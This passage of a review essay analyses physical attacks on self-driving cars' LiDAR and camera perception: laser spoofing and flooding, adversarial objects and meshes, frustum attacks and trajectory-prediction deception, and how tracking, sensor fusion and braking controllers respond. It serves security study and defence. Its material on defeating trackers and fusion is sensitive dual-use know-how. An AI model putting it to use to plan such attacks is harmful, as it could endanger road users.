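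The team also attacked a vehicle that Autoware was driving, at night and at no more than 15 km/h. Autoware failed to detect an inflatable car when the laser removed the car's points, and in the other attack it detected a ghost wall. The detector in this test was a conventional clustering program, so neither attack relied on a weakness of neural networks.

The road was straight and flat, and the attackers knew the height of the sensor, so their system only had to turn horizontally. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malicious software inside LiDARs, still describes spoofing as hard to sustain against moving targets. That is probably true on hills, on bends and in dense traffic, but it is no longer true for a car on an open road. Independent confirmation would help, because the other main report of spoofing at this speed and distance, *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues,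 2025), has the same nine authors as the report of this test.

### Defences in the sensor

Most of these protections are old ideas. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), Shin and colleagues suggested in 2017 using random pulse directions, random waveforms, a narrower receiving angle and overlapping sensors, but warned that none was fully satisfactory. Manufacturers later added timing randomisation and fingerprinting for a different purpose, so both are weaker than a security feature should be.

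Sato and colleagues recommend strengthening both, but a more complex fingerprint requires more pulses per measurement. Eye safety limits how much light a LiDAR may emit, so dividing that light among more pulses would shorten the sensor's range.

A flooding attack should be easier to detect than to prevent, since it turns part of the point cloud into noise, but recovering the scene is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that the finished points no longer contain enough information to do this. It proposes using the full waveform, a record of all the light that reached the sensor over time, in which a true echo may survive beside the false ones. This would require sensors that output far more data than a list of distances.

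### Which results have held up

The drive-by tests confirm that a small printed object can evade a particular detector. The cardboard ornament confirms that the rooftop attack on vehicles can work physically, but not its reported success rate, since nobody seems to have built Tu and colleagues' universal mesh and tried it on many cars. Their mesh may keep more of its effect when built than the ornaments in *AE-Morpher* did, because they optimised it over thousands of cars and positions. The unaltered couch would be the easiest of their results to check, because it needs no printing and its effect should depend less on exactly where the beams land.

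Ghost vehicles are easier to create on the VLP-16 than the early papers claimed, and much harder to create on sensors with unpredictable timing. These measurements undermine Adv-LiDAR the most, because its carefully positioned points are unnecessary on the VLP-16, the only one of these sensors on which an attacker can place them.

Hau and colleagues expected an attacker using their removal attack to displace at most 200 points by predicting the sensor's timing. Flooding displaces thousands of points without any prediction, and it sends them to random distances, much as their simulation did. On many LiDARs, it is now feasible to hide a car that is close to the sensor and has thousands of points, the case they thought hardest.

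FLAT has not been tested physically. The closest physical results are laser attacks on LiDAR positioning. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world laser attack on a robot's positioning over a long route, and *D-SLAMSpoof* makes such attacks effective in cities and indoors, where they had often failed. Both attacks corrupt the position estimate over a whole journey, whereas FLAT requires corrupting it within a single sweep.

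## From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

A detector only produces boxes around objects. Before a self-driving car brakes or swerves, its software usually combines results from several sensors, tracks each object over time, predicts where it will go and plans a path around it. Each of these steps can correct a wrong detection or make it worse. In Apollo, the tracker compares successive frames to estimate each obstacle's speed, acceleration and turning rate. A prediction module then extrapolates the obstacle's path, and a planning module decides whether to stop, yield or change lane.

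### Missed sweeps and lost objects

Suppose a tracker deletes an object after five misses in a row, and until then assumes the object has kept moving as before. The LiDAR completes ten sweeps a second, and an attack makes the detector miss a car in 10 of 20 sweeps. The attack's success rate per frame is therefore 50%, whatever order the misses come in. If hits and misses alternate, the tracker never loses the car. If the ten misses come together, the tracker deletes the car at the fifth, and the software has no record of it for about half a second. At 50 km/h, the self-driving car covers 7 m in that time.

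If each sweep is a miss with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average number of sweeps until *m* misses in a row is

(1 − *pᵐ*) / ((1 − *p*) *pᵐ*)

With *m* = 5, a detector that misses a car in 10% of sweeps loses it on average about once every 111,000 sweeps, or three hours. At a 50% miss rate, it loses the car about once every 62 sweeps, and at 90%, about once every seven.

Independence between sweeps is a poor assumption for a persistent attack. An adversarial object keeps its shape from one sweep to the next, and a laser can keep firing, so whatever fooled the detector once will probably fool it again. With a *p* = 0.5 chance of missing each sweep, the chance of missing five particular sweeps is 3% if they are independent, but it approaches 50% if the attack works either on all five or on none. In 2019, Apollo missed the printed object 36 times in a row, which looks much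 more like the all-or-none case.

An attacker creating a ghost object has to get past the opposite rule, since a tracker may ignore a new object until it has appeared several times. If the rule requires three detections in a row and the ghost appears in 75% of sweeps, the same formula gives an average wait of five or six sweeps, or about half a second. The rule also makes it easier to hide a real object. If the detector still finds a car in 30% of sweeps, the tracker would take 51 sweeps on average to accept it, or about five seconds.

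How long a hiding attack must last depends on the car's speed. In their 2021 study of objects that evade both camera and LiDAR, Cao and colleagues use a braking distance of 7 m at 40 km/h. If the car would normally detect an obstacle from 40 m away, the obstacle has to stay hidden for the next 33 m, which takes three seconds or 30 LiDAR sweeps. In practice, a somewhat shorter time is enough, because the 7 m figure assumes very hard braking with no delay before it starts.

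### Two sensors and one deceptive object

A camera should help if the attack affects only the LiDAR, but how much it helps depends on how the software combines the two detectors' results. Suppose the LiDAR detector misses a car in 90% of cases and the camera detector independently misses it in 10%. If the software accepts an object that either detector reports, it misses the car only when both do, in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of cases. If it requires both detectors to agree, it misses the car in 91%. Requiring agreement works better against ghosts, because the software then rejects an object that only the LiDAR detector reports.

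Autoware's combined detector requires agreement, which is why the simulated removal attack of 2022 left it with no detected vehicles despite unaltered camera images.

These multiplications also assume that the two sensors fail independently. Cao and colleagues designed a single misshapen object to make both fail at once, since an object's shape affects both the laser points and the image. The systems they attacked use rule-based fusion, in which separate networks process the two inputs and hand-written rules merge the results. They counted an attack as successful only when both networks missed the object, because no merging rule could then recover it.

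Researchers paired two versions of Apollo's LiDAR network with Apollo's camera network and with YOLOv3, a widely used image detector. The altered traffic cones and benches evaded every pair they were tested on in all 100 KITTI scenes, and the altered toy cars did so in 91 to 97 scenes. The same pairs detected every unaltered object. Combining LiDAR and camera detection therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew both networks. Toy cars made for one pair also fooled the others about 75% of the time.

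A small test with real sensors supports the idea that one shape can evade both LiDAR and camera detection. Cao and colleagues printed a cone at less than a sixth of its full size, put it on a paper road, and recorded it with a VLP-16 LiDAR and a phone camera. The networks missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions but detected an ordinary one at 19. At full scale, these positions would be only 3 to 3.5 m from the sensors. A car at normal speed could not stop in that distance, so it matters more whether the cone also evades detection by real sensors at 10 or 20 m.

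### When the camera chooses where to look

In a cascaded detector, the camera network draws a 2D box around each car in the image. The software extends that box into a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off, and searches only the LiDAR points inside it. Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Universal Physical Attacks On Cascaded Camera-Lidar 3D Object Detection Models*, attacked one such detector, a Frustum-PointNet that used YOLOv3 as its camera network.

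Researchers put a mesh on the roofs of KITTI cars and optimised its shape and colours. Average precision at moderate difficulty, with boxes compared from above at an IoU of 0.7, fell from 83.6% to 37.8% when they attacked only the LiDAR stage, to 36.0% when they attacked only the image stage, and to 22.7% when they attacked both.

The 37.8% figure is the most informative because the researchers supplied the correct 2D boxes for that test, so even a perfect camera stage would not have prevented the loss. A cascade can fail at either stage, so it behaves much like a rule that requires agreement. The size of the effect is less certain because the study did not test a plain sphere on the roof, and Cheng and colleagues later found that a plain sphere alone caused much of the drop in LiDAR detectors' performance.

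The same team later compared cascaded detectors with designs that learn from both sensors at once. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) report that the car evaded detection by each type more than half the time, and that the image contributed more to the attack than the point cloud did.

### Mixing image and LiDAR features

Feature-level fusion combines the sensors' data earlier, inside the network. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) tested MMF, a detector that projects image features into 3D and merges them with LiDAR features. They extended the 2020 rooftop attack to a mesh with optimised colours, again using one mesh for all vehicles. The table gives the percentage of detected vehicles that disappeared at an IoU threshold of 0.7. XENITH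 is a larger dataset recorded in North American cities.

| Detector | Input the attack targets | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| LiDAR and camera | None (random mesh) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| LiDAR and camera | LiDAR | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| LiDAR and camera | Image | 26.1 | 42.8 |
| LiDAR and camera | Both | 32.8 | 43.2 |

Fusing LiDAR with camera images greatly reduced the success of an attacker who considered only the LiDAR. On KITTI, the success rate fell from 31.9% to 8.0%, barely above that of a random mesh. But an attacker who also chose the mesh's colours succeeded at least as often as against LiDAR alone. Tu and colleagues conclude that adding images makes the detector more vulnerable. The XENITH results support this, but on KITTI the difference is less than one percentage point.

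The projection step also creates ghosts far from the mesh. A camera records the direction of an object but not its distance, so a mesh 10 m away can appear beside a wall 60 m away in the image. If the software attaches the mesh's image features to the wall's LiDAR points, the detector may report a vehicle at the wall. Small timing differences between the sensors make such mistakes more likely, because a camera takes its image in an instant while a LiDAR needs a whole sweep. The attack on both inputs created at least one ghost in 11.8% of XENITH cases.

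Training on adversarial meshes and filtering noise from the image features together lowered the share of vehicles hidden on XENITH from 43.2% to 3.6%. The combination reduced the ghost rate only to 7.5%, probably because better features do not fix a wrong match between a pixel and a point. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 84.6% to 84.0% average precision.

The attack also lost much of its effect on unfamiliar data, with meshes made on one dataset hiding only 13% to 14% of vehicles in the other. The attacker in these tests had full access to the detector, which a real attacker might also have because a carmaker cannot count on keeping its software secret.

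Images may be the weaker input in other sensor combinations too. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares five camera-radar designs and finds that disturbing the image does far more damage than disturbing the radar points. The comparison depends on how strong the researchers made each disturbance, so it only weakly supports the LiDAR results.

### False points in line with a real car

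A laser attack can work without fooling the camera, because a camera does not measure distance directly. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* describes the frustum attack, which adds a few tens of false LiDAR points in front of or behind a real vehicle, along the camera's line of sight to it. The camera correctly detects a vehicle in that direction, but its detection is consistent with both the false position and the true one.

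If a real car is 1.8 m wide and 20 m away, its frustum is 1.1 m wide at a distance of 12 m. False points anywhere in that width match the camera's 2D box. The attacker needs to know where the real vehicle is, but nothing about the detector. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that the attack compromised fusion at all three levels it covers, which are semantic labels, features and tracking. The tests used five fusion models and three LiDAR-only designs.

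Sensor fusion does restrict the attacker. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International notes that a system can recognise false points that are far out of place in the camera's view. A ghost object should therefore be harder to create on an empty road than in line with traffic, at least if the software requires the sensors to agree.

The same article reports that the frustum attack can shift a car's perceived position by several metres. One of the researchers, Pajic, told the magazine that this can make adaptive cruise control react as if the vehicle ahead were slowing down or speeding up. If the perceived position moves 3 m closer over half a second, the tracker calculates an extra closing speed of 6 m/s. The cruise control may then brake hard, even though the detector has neither missed the car nor reported one on an empty road.

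### A parked car that seems to pull out

Prediction can amplify much smaller errors. If the box around a parked car drifts 15 cm towards the road in half a second, the car appears to move at 0.3 m/s. Extrapolating that speed over four seconds puts the car 1.2 m into the lane.

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* tests a cardboard attack in 100 nuScenes scenes, using a system that connects the PIXOR detector to a tracker, the prediction network Trajectron++ and a path planner. The reported "collision rate" of up to 63% is the share of cases in which the parked car's predicted path crosses the path that the self-driving car had planned, not the share that end in a crash. In over half of 400 tests, the planner responded with sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change.

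An attacker needs a lot of information to achieve this. The highest rate required 2,000 queries to the complete chain of models. Positions optimised with Trajectron++ reached a rate of at most 31% on a different prediction network.

In the road test, a car with a 32-beam LiDAR drove past a parked car with two A3-sized sheets of cardboard beside it. The attack changed the planned path by more than 1 m on average in 18 of 20 runs at 5 or 10 km/h, while randomly placed cardboard never did so in ten runs. The random placement is a good control, though the number of runs is small. At 5 km/h, moving the sheets by 30 cm reduced the successes from five out of five to one, and driving a metre to the left or right reduced them to two and three, respectively.

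The researchers recorded the LiDAR data while driving and ran the software on it afterwards, so no attack in this test could have made the car brake. The planner made its decisions from real sensor data, but the car never carried them out, so its sensors never recorded what would have followed.

### Braking for nothing

Cao and colleagues faced a similar limit in 2019, when they tested how Apollo would react to Adv-LiDAR's ghost vehicles. They used Sim-control, a tool that replays recorded sensor data through Apollo 3.0. In their first scenario, the ghost appeared in front of a moving car, and Apollo braked from 43 km/h to zero within a second.

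Few real cars could do that, because it requires decelerating at about 1.2 g. Cao and colleagues point out that Sim-control has no physics engine, so the simulated car follows the planner's commands exactly. They also built the input from frames in which the attack had already succeeded. The test shows that Apollo would decide to brake for a ghost that appears in every frame, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker could produce one on a road.

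In the second scenario, the ghost stood in front of a car waiting at a red light, and the car did not move when the light turned green. Apollo can steer around stationary obstacles, but by default it needs 15 m of space to do so, and the ghost was closer than that. This seems the more practical of the two attacks, because it is much easier to keep a laser aimed at a stationary car. It is also less dangerous, though a blocked junction could delay an ambulance.

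Sudden braking becomes dangerous when another vehicle is close behind. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the one behind needs a time gap at least as long as its reaction time to avoid a collision. In a simulation by Yahia and colleagues, a ghost created with a mirror made a car brake from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the vehicle behind ran into it. The same happened with all three mirror arrangements they list. Whether the second vehicle crashes depends on how closely and attentively it follows, so the simulation shows that a crash is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

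A survey of sensor attacks, *SoK* (2025), traces the same chain from false LiDAR points to braking, provided LiDAR dominates the fusion. It also covers attacks that slow the detector, so that even a correct box can arrive too late. At 50 km/h, a half-second delay leaves the car 7 m less in which to brake.

### Cruise control and emergency braking

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated the last step before the brakes, using two simple controllers. Adaptive cruise control kept a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking acted when the time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, fell below 1.2 seconds.

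They made objects vanish, appear, shift or flicker by altering the detector's output directly, without simulating the attacks. The table gives their main results.

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead disappears for more than 0.4 s on a highway | Collision in 27.3% of runs |
| Ghost appears on a highway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs |
| Distance overestimated by 20% on a highway | Braking delayed by 0.5 s on average |
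| Detections flicker from frame to frame | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and started assessing the danger again, which delayed braking by 0.6 seconds on average. At ten sweeps a second, a tracker that kept a missing object for five sweeps would continue tracking it through a 0.4-second gap in detection. It would also keep a falsely detected object for longer after the attack stopped.

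Of the ghost objects that caused false braking, 72.6% lasted less than 0.3 seconds. When Ganiuly and colleagues required three consecutive detections before emergency braking, false braking fell by 63.7%. A ghost that persists would still pass this test, and the rule also delays braking for real obstacles. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced the highway collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% but increased journey times by 6.8%.

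The percentages are a poor guide to real attacks, because the researchers chose how long and how often each error occurred. The baseline is also puzzling. They report emergency braking in 6.1% of normal runs, but the minimum time to collision across all of those runs was 1.6 seconds, and the controller should brake only below 1.2 seconds. The mechanisms are more believable than the rates, since a controller with no memory would react late to an object that had briefly vanished from the detections.

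### Missed objects and ghosts compared

A missed object can cause a worse crash than a false detection, because the car may hit it without braking. In 2021, Cao and colleagues put their altered cone in a simulated lane, and a car driven by Apollo 5.0 hit it at 30 km/h in all 100 runs. The car stopped for an ordinary cone every time. The simulator supplied both camera and LiDAR data, but neither network detected the altered cone in any frame, so tracking and fusion received no detections of it. The 100 runs used one cone, one road and one speed, so they amount to a single scenario repeated with small variations.

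The attacker has to keep an object hidden for most of the car's approach, whereas a ghost may need to last only a few sweeps. Ghosts are therefore the easier way to disturb a car, though they usually cause harm only if another vehicle is following too closely. A separate emergency braking system with radar might still stop the car for a hidden obstacle. Cao and colleagues doubt this would be enough, citing a study in which such systems in popular cars failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time.

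Two experiments attacked real cars driving themselves, both with Autoware at low speed. One was Yahia and colleagues' mirror test, in which the car stopped for the ghost, and the other was Sato and colleagues' laser attacks. The studies of camera and LiDAR fusion, Adv-LiDAR, trajectory prediction and safety controllers did not include such a test. The two experiments confirm that a false detection can make a car brake, but because a car at low speed can stop within a few metres, they don't show what would happen in traffic at 50 or 100 km/h.
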